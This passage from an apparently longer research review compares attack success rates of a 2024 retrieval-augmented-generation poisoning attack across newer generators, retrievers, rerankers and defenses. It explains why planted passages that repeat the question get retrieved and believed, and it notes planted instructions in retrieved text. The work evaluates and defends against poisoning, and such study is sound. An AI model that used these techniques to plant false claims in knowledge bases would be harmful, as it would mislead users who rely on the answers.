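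Extra correct passages weaken the attack in two ways. They can outrank planted passages and push them out of the top five, so the generator receives fewer copies of the false claim. They also state the right answer, which gives the generator evidence against the copies that remain.

F1 measures only the first of these effects. If two of the five retrieved passages are planted, F1 is 0.4 whether the three genuine passages state the correct answer or only discuss a similar subject. But the attack is probably much less likely to succeed when they state the correct answer.

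The 2024 tests with a fixed mix of passages suggest that both effects matter. With one planted passage and four genuine ones from the standard corpus, the attack still succeeded on 48% of Natural Questions and 54% of HotpotQA questions. The benchmark's rates were lower to begin with, at 62% and 81%, and scaling the 2024 results by them for a fair comparison gives about 30% for Natural Questions and 44% for HotpotQA. The medium expansion produced 11% and 20%, less than half of each estimate.

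This calculation is rough, because a different generator may not respond to mixed passages in proportion. If it holds, the expanded corpora weakened the attack more than replacing four of the five planted passages with ordinary ones would. Either many questions had no planted passages in their context, or passages that state the correct answer counter a false claim much better than the near misses a standard corpus tends to supply.

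The comparison also limits the attacker to five planted passages. An attacker who expected to face many correct passages could plant more, so the 11% doesn't show that the attack stops working on well-covered questions.

### Similarity metric and retrieval depth

Zhang and colleagues also varied the generator, the retriever, the similarity metric and the retrieval depth. The metric, which is either dot product or cosine similarity, and the depth affect the success rate in different ways.

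The similarity metric can affect an answer only by changing which passages reach the generator, or their order. If planted passages fill nearly all five slots under both metrics, any large difference in success rate must come from passage order or random variation between runs. F1 is therefore the first thing to check when two studies report different effects of the metric.

Retrieval depth has a more direct effect. With five planted passages, at least half of the context is genuine at a depth of ten, and at least three quarters at a depth of 20. On the standard Natural Questions corpus, most of the extra passages will be related to the question but won't answer it, since so few passages answer any one question. On an expanded corpus, more of them will state the correct answer. A result from the standard corpus may therefore understate how much a deeper search helps when correct passages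 are plentiful.

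## Results with newer language models

The 2025 benchmark's lower rates could come from a generator that is harder to mislead than those in the 2024 experiment. All eight generators in that experiment were easy to mislead, with the black-box attack succeeding on 88% to 97% of Natural Questions, but all eight date from 2023 or earlier. Four later studies reran the attack as a baseline for their own new attack or defense, covering newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and others. The baseline runs differ most in how much of the generator's context the planted passages fill.

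### Nine generators given the same passages

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, study what happens when several attackers target the same question. They also ran each attack on its own, and their run of the black-box attack is close to the 2024 test. They planted five passages per question, retrieved five passages with Contriever using dot product, and set the temperature to 0.3. For questions with a short factual answer, they scored responses by substring matching.

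The wrong answers are more uniform than in 2024. GPT-4o wrote eight for each of 100 questions, with instructions to make each as plausible as the correct answer, and the team reviewed them by hand. The team excluded yes/no questions and others with few plausible wrong answers. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/600, which is consistent with 100 questions and six wrong answers each, rather than eight.

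| Generator | Released | Black-box ASR | White-box ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 91.5% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2025 | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 85.8% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 85.6% | 87.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2023 | 81.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | 73.8% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2024 | 71.0% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 62.8% | 72.8% |
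| Mean of the nine | | 81.2% | 84.5% |

Chen, Yang and colleagues don't name the question set they used for the commercial models and DeepSeek-R1. But the retrieval F1 for each of the seven attacks they compare is identical to the Natural Questions figure, so all nine generators almost certainly received the same Natural Questions passages. The black-box attack's F1 is 0.974, which means that on average 4.87 of the five retrieved passages were planted.

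GPT-4o gave the target answer 62.8% of the time, far less often than the other models. Its 600 answers aren't independent, because six of them share each question. The 95% margin of error is therefore between about four points, the margin for 600 independent answers, and nine, the margin for 100. The 23-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 is well outside that margin, but the order of the top five models could easily change with another sample of questions.

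Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 were also in the 2024 experiment, so their results help to roughly separate the effect of the new setup from that of the new models. GPT-3.5 fell from 92% to 86%, and Vicuna-7B from 88% to 82%. If the new setup lowers every model's result by about six points, GPT-4's 97% from 2024 would become 91%, still 28 points above GPT-4o. But two models are weak evidence for this correction, and the new setup may not affect every model equally.

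The instruction to the generator is one reason to expect the effects to differ between models. Under the 2024 instruction, the model had to base its answer on the passages, but Chen, Yang and colleagues told the model to decline only if it doesn't know the answer and the passages don't contain it. That wording makes it easier for a model to give a right answer it learned in training. It can't fully explain GPT-4o's result, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash presumably learned most of the same answers, and they gave the target answer more often than any other model in the table. My best guess is that developers train their models differently on how much weight to give supplied text, but the experiment doesn't test this.

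White-box passages succeeded more often than black-box ones with six of the nine generators. The gains were largest for the three models with the lowest black-box rates, at 15 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 10 each for Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o. Retrieval can't explain these gains, because an average of 4.89 white-box passages reached the context, against 4.87 black-box ones. In 2024, the black-box passages were slightly more persuasive once they filled the context. So a generator's resistance also depends on the form of the planted text, and a single rate per model hides some of that variation.

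Automatic scoring doesn't seem to have inflated these rates. When Chen, Yang and colleagues checked Llama-3-8B's answers by hand, they found a success rate of 82% on Natural Questions, compared with 76% by substring matching in the same trials. On MS MARCO, the rate was 63% by hand, compared with 66% by substring matching combined with a GPT-3.5 check.

### Three open models under a stricter score

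Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, reran the 2024 attack from its official code on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For each of 100 questions per dataset, they planted five passages and retrieved five with Contriever. GPT-5-mini wrote the passages, and Gemma, a small Google model, checked them before planting. Gemma wasn't one of the generators under attack, whereas in the 2024 experiment GPT-4 both wrote passages and was a target.

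Their score is stricter than substring matching. An answer counts as a success only if it contains the target answer and doesn't contain the correct one:

$$\text{strict ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{answer } i \text{ contains } R_i\right]\,\left(1-\mathbb{1}\left[\text{answer } i \text{ contains } C_i\right]\right)$$

Here *M* is the number of target questions, *R* is the target answer and *C* is the correct answer. Under this rule, GPT-4's 2024 reply about *The Phantom of the Opera*, which named both composers, counts as a failed attack. Strict ASR can undercount successful attacks, because a reply that names the correct answer only to reject it also counts as a failure, even though the user would get the wrong answer.

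| Generator | NQ, black-box | NQ, white-box | HotpotQA, black-box | HotpotQA, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 96% | 89% | 90% |
| Mean | 89.7% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 90.3% |

Of the four studies, this one is the closest to a replication, and its black-box rates are close to 90% on both datasets. These rates are four to seven points below the 2024 means of 94.0% on Natural Questions and 96.6% on HotpotQA, but they were measured with a score that can only lower them. The three generators are also hard to tell apart. On Natural Questions, the 95% intervals for Llama-3.1-8B (78% to 91%) and Qwen2.5-7B (85% to 96%) overlap.

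*Divide and Doubt* reports much lower averages for the attack, 54% on Natural Questions and 53% on HotpotQA. These averages cover 27 combinations of three generators and nine RAG systems, eight of which have a defense. On Natural Questions, the three undefended combinations average 90% and the 24 defended ones average 50%. Two defenses that filter out passages closely resembling one another cut the rate to between 3% and 5%. The 54% average therefore reflects this mix of defenses and isn't evidence against the 2024 result.

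Chen, Wei and colleagues also reran some of the simpler baselines from 2024. False statements without the question text succeeded on 85% to 90% of HotpotQA questions but only 36% to 40% of Natural Questions. The full attack, which includes the question text, succeeded on 89% to 91% of HotpotQA questions and 86% to 92% of Natural Questions. As in 2024, adding the question text made almost no difference on HotpotQA but more than doubled the success rate on Natural Questions.

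Planted instructions succeeded on 41% to 59% of HotpotQA questions with the three open models, compared with 93% with PaLM 2 in 2024. The stricter score may account for part of the drop, but it lowered the success rate of the false-statement attack by only a few points. The open models seem to follow instructions in a retrieved passage less readily than PaLM 2 did, but they repeat false claims almost as often.

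### Five planted passages among ten

In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) evaluate a defense with six generators, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their main results are with the defense on. Under the black-box attack, GPT-5 gave the target answer for none of the HotpotQA or Natural Questions questions and for 6% of the MS MARCO questions. But the defense had removed 95% to 100% of the planted passages before GPT-5 received the context, so these rates measure the filter and are almost no evidence of how GPT-5 handles a planted passage.

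Jiao and colleagues report rates without a defense only for GPT-4o and Llama-2-13B. In these runs the retriever returned ten passages instead of five, so half of the context was genuine even when all five planted passages were retrieved. The rest of the setup was close to the original: they used the same retriever, the passages that Zou and colleagues had released, substring matching and an almost identical instruction. They averaged three runs.

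| Generator | Planted / retrieved | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 / 10 | 32% | 22% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 5 / 10 | 30% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama-2-13B | 3 / 10 | 74% | 68% | 72% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5 / 10 | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| Llama-2-13B, 2024 experiment | 5 / 5 | 98% | 95% | 91% |

With five more passages in the context, Llama-2-13B's rate was 21 points lower than in 2024 on HotpotQA, 15 lower on Natural Questions and 4 lower on MS MARCO. This order makes sense because in 2024 the planted passages had taken essentially every slot on HotpotQA, so retrieving more passages added genuine text where there had been almost none. On MS MARCO, genuine passages already held about half a slot on average, so the change was smaller.

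A separate test on HotpotQA supports the idea that having some genuine text matters more than how much there is. With three planted passages, Llama-2-13B gave the target answer for 76% of questions when the retriever returned five passages (two genuine) and 74% when it returned ten (seven genuine).

When five of the ten passages were planted, the attack's success rate was lower against GPT-4o than against Llama-2-13B by 47 percentage points on HotpotQA, 40 on Natural Questions and 64 on MS MARCO. GPT-4o also answered 63% to 73% of questions correctly, compared with 23% to 30% for Llama-2-13B. With equal numbers of genuine and planted passages, the choice of generator can determine whether the attack usually succeeds or usually fails.

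Some of the attack's successes against Llama-2-13B are ambiguous. On MS MARCO, 87% of the model's answers contained the target answer and 23% contained the correct one, so at least 10% contained both. Strict ASR would count these as failures, which would lower the 87% to 77% or less. For GPT-4o, the two shares add up to 103% on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions, so the overlap there could be as small as three points.

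### One planted passage among five

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the 2024 attack with one planted passage per question and five retrieved passages. The planted passage was retrieved for 97% to 100% of the questions, depending on the dataset, so nearly every answer was based on one planted passage and four genuine ones.

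| Generator | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 67% | 61% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 77% | 57% |
| PaLM 2, 2024 experiment | 48% | 54% | 44% |

The rates for the GPT models are averages over ten repetitions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The PaLM 2 row comes from the 2024 tests in which Zou and colleagues set the mix by hand and scored by substring matching instead. On MS MARCO with GPT-4o mini as the generator, substring matching gave 58%, the judge 69% and a hand count 73%. The 58% is the fair comparison with PaLM 2's 44%, so a single false passage was at least as effective against this newer model as against PaLM 2.

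Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that the 2024 attack works only when planted passages outnumber the ones that give the correct answer. Their own table doesn't fit that claim well, since one planted passage among five succeeded on more than half of the questions in every cell. This may be because few of the retrieved passages are relevant. They had GPT-4o mini judge the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions in a system with no planted passages, and for most questions fewer than three were relevant. A single planted passage often competes with one or two passages that state the correct answer and several that don't address the question.

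Other studies also found single-passage success rates well above zero. Chen, Yang and colleagues inserted the best single passage from each attack directly into the retrieved set, and the black-box passage succeeded 61% of the time. With five passages, the rate was 74% for Llama-3-8B, their default generator. In *DenialRAG* (2026), a one-passage version of the 2024 attack succeeded against Mistral-7B on 68%, 73% and 61% of questions in three question sets. In *Divide and Doubt*, five passages succeeded against Mistral-7B about 90% of the time, even under the stricter score.

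The number of planted passages seems to matter less for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o gave the target answer for 52% of questions with one planted passage and 63% with five, while GPT-3.5 did so for 54% and 86%. The one-passage and five-passage figures come from different studies with different scoring, so the 11-point increase for GPT-4o may not be real.

### Differences between models when all five passages agree

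The table below gives the lowest and highest black-box rates among the undefended generators in each study. The range tends to widen as a study tests more models, so the ranges for two or four models probably understate the variation.

| Study | Planted / retrieved | Generators | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 / 5 | 8 | 88–97% | 93–99% |
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | 5 / 5 | 3 | 86–92% | 89–91% |
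| Chen, Yang and colleagues | 5 / 5 | 9 | 63–92% | not tested |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 1 / 5 | 4 | 52–69% | 60–83% |
| Jiao and colleagues | 5 / 10 | 2 | 40–80% | 30–77% |

On HotpotQA, the generators' results are within six points of each other when planted passages fill the context. When genuine passages are also present, the spread is 23 points in a comparison of four models and 47 points in a comparison of two. If all five passages agree, only the generator's training can contradict them, and most models give the passages' answer. If the passages conflict, the answer depends on how the model resolves the conflict, and models evidently do this in different ways.

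The nine-generator run on Natural Questions is an exception, with a spread of 29 points between models even though planted passages filled 97% of the slots. GPT-4o accounts for about eight of those points, and the two Llama-3 models for about eleven more. Part of the spread may come from the setup. Llama-3-8B gave the target answer for 74% of questions in this run, while its close successor Llama-3.1-8B reached 86% in *Divide and Doubt* under a stricter score. That 12-point difference is larger than most gaps between models within a single study.

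The 2024 data suggested that the choice of generator could explain at most nine points of the 2025 benchmark's 35-point gap on Natural Questions. In the nine-generator run, however, GPT-4o's rate was 23 points below GPT-3.5's on identical passages. A different generator could therefore explain much more of the gap, and perhaps most of it if the scoring rule and the instruction also changed.

### Newer models are not consistently harder to mislead

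A generator's release date doesn't predict how often it gives the target answer. Of the nine tested, the four from 2025 gave it for 86% to 92% of questions, the three from 2024 for 63% to 74%, and the two older ones for 82% and 86%. GPT-4o was more resistant than GPT-3.5 when all five passages were planted, but less resistant on HotpotQA and MS MARCO when only one was. Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to help much, since DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of reasoning first, had the same rate as GPT-3.5.

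Model size isn't a reliable guide to how vulnerable a model is to planted passages. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at the top of the table with Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. One possible reason is that developers have trained recent models to rely on the documents they receive, which is useful in an ordinary RAG system but harmful when some of those documents are poisoned.

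Tests on models from late 2025 and 2026 are harder to compare with the 2024 result. *DenialRAG* includes GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, but it plants one passage per question rather than five. Its results give little reason to think these models ignore planted text. One baseline attack, a passage containing a direct instruction, succeeded against GPT-5.2 on 91% to 99% of questions across the three sets. The most effective attack varied by model, so a low success rate for one kind of passage doesn't imply a low rate for another.

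*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested its own attack on GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 and other models in 15 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 47% for GPT-5.3 to 93% for Llama 4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 60%. These rates aren't comparable with the five-passage results, because the attack is different and some of the planted content is malicious instructions, which safety training may lead a model to refuse. The sample is also small, so the rates are imprecise. GPT-5.3's 47% is 7 successes in 15, with a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 70%.

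## Results with other retrievers

Most of the success rates so far come from systems that used Contriever. Other systems search by shared words, use newer embedding models, or use a second model to reorder the search results. Several studies ran the 2024 attack, or a close variant, on systems like these. Most of these studies also planted fewer than five passages per question, so a low success rate may have little to do with the retriever.

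### Four kinds of retriever

The oldest kind still in wide use scores passages by the words they share with the question. BM25, the standard version, gives a passage *d* this score for a question *q*:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(a+1)}{f(t,d) + a\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here *f*(*t*, *d*) is how many times the word *t* appears in the passage, |*d*| is the passage's length, *L* is the average passage length in the corpus, and *a* and *b* are constants that the developer sets. IDF is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The fraction equals 1 for a word that appears once in a passage of average length, so if each question word in such a passage appears only once, the passage's score is the sum of those words' weights.

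BM25 scores a passage by the question words it contains, so a passage that repeats the question gets credit for all of them. A genuine passage about "What Child Is This?" might say that Dix "penned" the lyrics, and would then get no credit for the word "wrote" in the question. BM25 also favors shorter passages when the matching words are the same, and a planted passage in the standard test is about half as long as the average passage in the Natural Questions corpus.

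Dense retrievers such as Contriever, ANCE and BGE compare embeddings instead of words. ANCE learned from questions paired with relevant passages, and BGE is a newer family from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A passage's embedding reflects all of its text, so a passage that contains the question tends to have an embedding close to the question's. Contriever's training strengthens this tendency because it treats two random spans from the same document as a match. The spans often overlap, so the encoder learned to score exact wording matches higher.

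Graph-based retrievers store links between related documents and follow them from one passage to the next. A planted passage may match the question well but have few links to genuine documents, which could make it less likely to be retrieved.

The fourth kind is a pipeline with several stages. It splits documents into chunks, runs a fast first search, and hands the best candidates to a reranker, a model that reads the question and a passage together. Rerankers are too slow to run on millions of passages, so they only see what the first search found. Some pipelines run a word search and an embedding search side by side, which is called hybrid search. A common way to merge the two lists is reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each passage by its position in each list:

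$$\text{RRF}(d) = \sum_{\text{lists}} \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}(d)}$$

A passage ranked fifth in both lists scores 2/65, or 0.031, while one ranked first in one list and fiftieth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/110, or 0.025. Fusion therefore favors passages that rank high in both lists, as text that repeats the question usually does.

### Five planted documents against four retrievers

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested retrieval without a generator. They used 623 questions from two small scientific collections, SciFact (5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents). For each question, they planted five documents containing the question and counted how many reached the top ten. In the runs below, each planted document also contained an unrelated instruction.

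| Retriever | SciFact: questions with a planted document in the top ten | SciFact: mean number planted | NFCorpus: questions with a planted document in the top ten | NFCorpus: mean number planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 5.00 | 88% | 4.28 |
| LSA | 100% | 4.97 | 82% | 3.64 |
| Hybrid (BM25 and LSA) | 100% | 5.00 | 91% | 4.22 |
| BGE-small | 100% | not reported | 99% | not reported |

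LSA (latent semantic analysis) is an older method that derives embeddings from word counts. On SciFact, all four retrievers returned planted documents for every question, and the first three returned nearly all five. When the planted documents contained only the question, BGE-small returned at least one for every question in both collections.

The rates were lower on NFCorpus, probably because its questions are so short that the added instruction can easily outweigh them. After Sung and colleagues removed common words, NFCorpus questions averaged 2.5 words, compared with 8.3 for SciFact.

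Hybrid search didn't keep these documents out, since they matched the question in both the embedding search and the word search. It may work better against text that an attacker has tuned only for embeddings. In *Semantic Chameleon*, it cut the success rate of a different attack from 38% to 0%, but the rate was 20–44% when the attack also targeted the word search.

Sung and colleagues also tried reranking for variety, which prefers passages that don't repeat one another. This reranking left the share of questions with a planted document unchanged. Their method picks the most relevant candidate first, so a planted document at the top of the list always stays. It could still remove the other four planted documents, which would matter in the standard test because success there depends on how many of the five slots the attacker fills.

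Documents didn't always need an exact copy of the question to be retrieved. On 162 of the longer SciFact questions, documents with two randomly chosen question words (about a fifth of the question's usable words) reached the hybrid retriever's top ten for 40% of questions, and documents with four (about two-fifths) reached it for 90%. An attacker who guesses the user's wording imperfectly may therefore still get passages retrieved.

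These figures probably overstate what would happen in a corpus of millions. In a collection of 5,000 documents, few genuine documents are close to any one question, and a planted passage can enter the top ten more easily than the top five. The experiment also doesn't generate answers, so it has no ASR.

### Older and newer embedding models

The choice among the older dense retrievers seems to matter little. Zou and colleagues repeated their attack with ANCE and Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, and it remained effective with both.

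There is less evidence on newer embedding models, and the one direct comparison of success rates shows a difference. In *Joint-GCG*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a different attack, but they started by running Zou and colleagues' released passages unchanged. They planted one passage per question, retrieved five, used the same 100 questions per dataset as the 2024 experiment, and scored answers by substring matching.

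| Question set | Generator | ASR with Contriever-MS | ASR with BGE-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama-3-8B | 50% | 39% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2-7B | 34% | 31% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3-8B | 59% | 46% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2-7B | 60% | 46% |
| MS MARCO | Llama-3-8B | 51% | 31% |
| MS MARCO | Qwen2-7B | 49% | 27% |

The success rate was lower with BGE in all six comparisons, by 14 points on average. The gap was largest on MS MARCO, where Wang and colleagues report that the planted passage was among the five retrieved for 98% of questions with Contriever-MS and 70% with BGE.

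Missed retrievals explain about 15 of the 20 points between Contriever-MS and BGE on MS MARCO. With Contriever-MS and Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded on 51 of the 98 questions where the planted passage was retrieved, or 52%. If the same share held for the 70 questions where BGE retrieved it, the success rate would be 36%, but the measured rate was 31%. The other five points could be noise, or BGE may have retrieved better genuine passages alongside the planted one.

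Training on the right data alone doesn't explain BGE's lower rate, because Contriever-MS was trained on MS MARCO and still returned the planted passage almost every time. BGE may be better at distinguishing a passage that answers a question from one that repeats it, but the experiment doesn't test this.

With five planted passages, the effect of switching to BGE could be smaller or larger. The attacker has five chances to get a passage into the top five, but all five passages repeat the same question, so if BGE ranks one too low, it will probably rank the others too low as well. In the worst case for the attacker, the other four passages for each question would rank no better than the one Wang and colleagues tested. The 30% of MS MARCO questions without a retrieved planted passage would then still have none, and the success rate couldn't go much above 70%.

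### What mattered most across 432 configurations

Swapping one part at a time can't show whether the retriever matters more than the generator or the question set. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, instead ran every combination of a list of settings:

- BM25, BGE or a graph-based retriever;
- HotpotQA or MS MARCO;
- a retrieval depth of 2, 3 or 5;
- Llama 4 Scout or gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the generator;
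- one database with planted text, two databases with planted text in one, or two with planted text in both;
- chunks of 512 or 768 tokens, with an overlap of 64 or 100 tokens.

That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 432 configurations.

In this study, the researchers replaced the 2024 attack with their own adversarial passage for each question. They added it to one or both databases, so the generator typically received one or two planted passages instead of five. They also replaced the standard target questions with 100 pairs of similar questions, one from each set, to make the two sets easier to compare. The results are therefore useful for ranking the factors, but they can't be used to confirm or refute the ninety percent figure.

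Pereira and colleagues fitted a linear regression, which estimates the average change in an outcome when one setting changes and the others stay the same. The table gives the coefficients in percentage points. The published tables list only the five largest coefficients for each outcome, so a dash means the coefficient was no larger than the smallest one listed, about four points in both columns.

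| Change in the setup | Effect on how often a planted passage was retrieved | Effect on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 to BGE | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| BM25 to graph-based | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| HotpotQA to MS MARCO | −10.3 | – |
| Depth 2 to depth 3 | +4.2 | – |
| Depth 2 to depth 5 | +9.2 | – |
| Llama 4 Scout to gpt-oss-120b | – | +16.9 |
| One database to two | – | −4.4 |
| Planted text in one database to both | – | +6.2 |

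The generator had the largest effect on attack success rate. Switching from BM25 to BGE lowers the predicted rate by 7.3 points. Switching from Llama 4 Scout to gpt-oss-120b as well raises it by 16.9 points, for a net rise of 9.6. Compared with Llama 4 Scout, gpt-oss-120b declined to answer on 8 points fewer of the questions and answered correctly on 9 points fewer.

Retrieval depth and the question set clearly affected retrieval but had small average effects on the answers. A deeper search is more likely to include the planted passage, but it also brings in more genuine text, which partly offsets the effect on the answer.

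The effect of the retriever depended strongly on the question set, which the averages don't show. When Pereira and colleagues added interaction terms to the regression for ASR, the terms combining retriever and question set had the largest coefficients, averaging about 16 points in absolute size. BGE and the graph-based retriever were less exposed to planted passages mainly on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, planted passages reached the context most of the time with all three retrievers, and nearly always at a depth of five. In the one-passage comparison by Wang and colleagues, BGE's advantage was also largest on MS MARCO. The HotpotQA result fits the 2024 finding that planted passages get retrieved there with almost no effort.

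The published tables give no intervals for the coefficients, and all 432 configurations reuse the same question pairs. The order of the large effects is probably reliable, but a gap of two or three points between factors is only weak evidence that one has a larger effect.

### Pipelines with a reranker

*RIPRAG* (Lv, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used the black-box attack from 2024 as a baseline for its own attack and tested both on two pipelines. The simple one uses Contriever to find ten times as many candidates as it needs, then picks the best with the BGE-M3 reranker. The complex one searches with two newer embedding models, Qwen3-0.6B and BGE-M3, merges the results by reciprocal rank fusion, and applies the same reranker. Even the simple pipeline differs from the 2024 system, which had no reranker.

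The table shows the baseline's ASR with three planted passages per question or with one.

| Question set | Generator | Simple, 3 planted | Simple, 1 planted | Complex, 1 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | GLM4-9B | 48% | 35% | 29% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B | 52% | 32% | 32% |
| Natural Questions | InternLM2.5-7B | 60% | 46% | 39% |
| Natural Questions | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 39% | 26% | 23% |
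| HotpotQA | GLM4-9B | 71% | 54% | 53% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 75% | 51% | 55% |
| HotpotQA | InternLM2.5-7B | 82% | 60% | 59% |
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 65% | 43% | 39% |
| MS MARCO | GLM4-9B | 39% | 23% | 26% |
| MS MARCO | Qwen3-8B | 48% | 25% | 22% |
| MS MARCO | InternLM2.5-7B | 62% | 35% | 41% |
| MS MARCO | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 32% | 17% | 15% |

None of these 36 cells matches the standard test, because none has five planted passages. Lv and colleagues don't state the retrieval depth, the size of the corpora or the number of target questions. Three planted passages could fill at most 60% of the context if the depth was five, and at most 30% if it was ten.

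Lv and colleagues' table doesn't support their argument that the baseline deteriorates in the complex pipeline because it relies on simplified assumptions about retrieval. With one planted passage, the average success rate was 37% in the simple pipeline and 36% in the complex one, and no pair of cells differed by more than seven points. In the simple pipeline, planting one passage instead of three lowered the average success rate by 19 points. The choice of generator also mattered more than the pipeline. InternLM2.5-7B had the highest rate in all nine columns of results and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp the lowest, with gaps of 16 to 30 points.

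The two pipelines may perform alike because they end with the same reranker. When the first search returns ten times as many passages as needed, the planted passage is likely to be among them, and the reranker alone then determines whether it reaches the generator. The table therefore shows the effect of changing the first search in front of a reranker, but not the effect of the reranker itself.

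Lv and colleagues also planted white-box passages tuned for Contriever in the complex pipeline, which doesn't use Contriever. They succeeded less often than the black-box passages in 10 of 12 cells, averaging 30% against 36%. Repeating the question, as the black-box passages do, transfers between retrievers better than tuning text for one model.

### Low rates without a new retriever

Rates this low also occur with plain Contriever and no reranker. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the 2024 attack as a baseline in *InceptionRAG*, using the full-size corpora. They planted two passages per question and retrieved ten, so at least eight of the retrieved passages were genuine. They scored by substring matching and also accepted paraphrases of the target answer, which can only raise the rate.

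| Generator | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 76% | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 32% | 57% | 47% |

In 2024, the attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 92% of Natural Questions with the same retriever and corpus, compared with 33% here. The most likely reason for the drop is that planted passages made up at most a fifth of the context, down from nearly all of it, though the instruction to the generator and the planted text may also have differed. The low rates in *RIPRAG* can therefore be explained without a better retriever.

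*InceptionRAG* also compares Contriever, Contriever-MS and ANCE, but only for its own attack, which uses different passages. The baseline rates above all come from Contriever, so they give no evidence of how the 2024 passages would perform with Contriever-MS or ANCE.

MS MARCO is the only dataset where the reranker may have made a difference. With one planted passage, success rates in the simple *RIPRAG* pipeline were 17% to 35% on MS MARCO, while Wang and colleagues measured 49% and 51% with Contriever-MS and no reranker. The rates were much closer on HotpotQA, at 43% to 60% in *RIPRAG* and 59% to 60% in Wang and colleagues' study. A reranker should help most where several genuine passages answer the question, as on MS MARCO. But the studies used different generators and possibly different retrieval depths, so the comparison is only suggestive.

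### Splitting documents and sorting them again

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, argue that existing attacks lose much of their effect in pipelines that split documents and rerank the pieces. They say that splitting can separate the text that attracts the retriever from the text that makes the false claim, and that rerankers give higher scores to coherent passages that answer the question directly.

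To measure the first cause, they divide the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity. A value of 1 means splitting lost no similarity. For the 2024 attack on Natural Questions, the median was 0.32 at a chunk size of 128, well below the 0.70 that Nie and colleagues say a chunk needs to survive reranking reliably.

This result probably doesn't apply to the standard test, where a planted passage has only about 40 words. If the chunk size is in tokens, such a passage fits in a single chunk, and splitting can't damage it. Then either the 0.32 comes from longer planted documents or the chunks are smaller than they seem. Pereira and colleagues found only minor differences between chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, as expected if the planted text fits in either.

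The argument about rerankers is harder to assess. It should hold for passages tuned to a retriever's parameters, because the tuning garbles their text. But the black-box passages contain the question followed by a direct, fluent, false answer, and a reranker scores relevance without checking facts, so it could promote them as easily as demote them. Nie and colleagues and Lv and colleagues both tested the 2024 attack as a rival to their own, so neither group had much reason to find the conditions where it works best.

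The simple *RIPRAG* pipeline could test how much of the original success rate remains after reranking. It already has Contriever, the three question sets and a reranker that can be switched off. The test would run the pipeline with and without the reranker, using five planted passages, a depth of five, and the same generator and instruction.

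## How much of the score survives a clean baseline and a stricter judge

Most of the success rates so far count any answer that contains the target answer, even if the system would have given the same answer without the attack or mentions the target only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured both problems in *Prevented is Not Protected*. They asked each question with and without planted passages, scored the poisoned answers in two ways, and then removed planted passages from the context to see which answers changed.

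### The rerun

Dahal and Xiong used Zou and colleagues' released code on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with Contriever retrieving the top five passages for each question. They planted one or five passages per question. Llama-3-8B was the main generator, and they checked some results with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B.

For each question they saved four answers, from clean and poisoned retrieval, each with and without a defense. The question, target answer, generator and decoding settings stayed the same, so a difference between the answers should come from the passages or the defense. The undefended answers matter most here because the ninety percent figure describes an undefended system.

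The table shows how many of 100 undefended answers contained the target answer, ignoring upper and lower case.

| Generator | Question set | None planted | One planted | Five planted | Rise with one | Rise with five |
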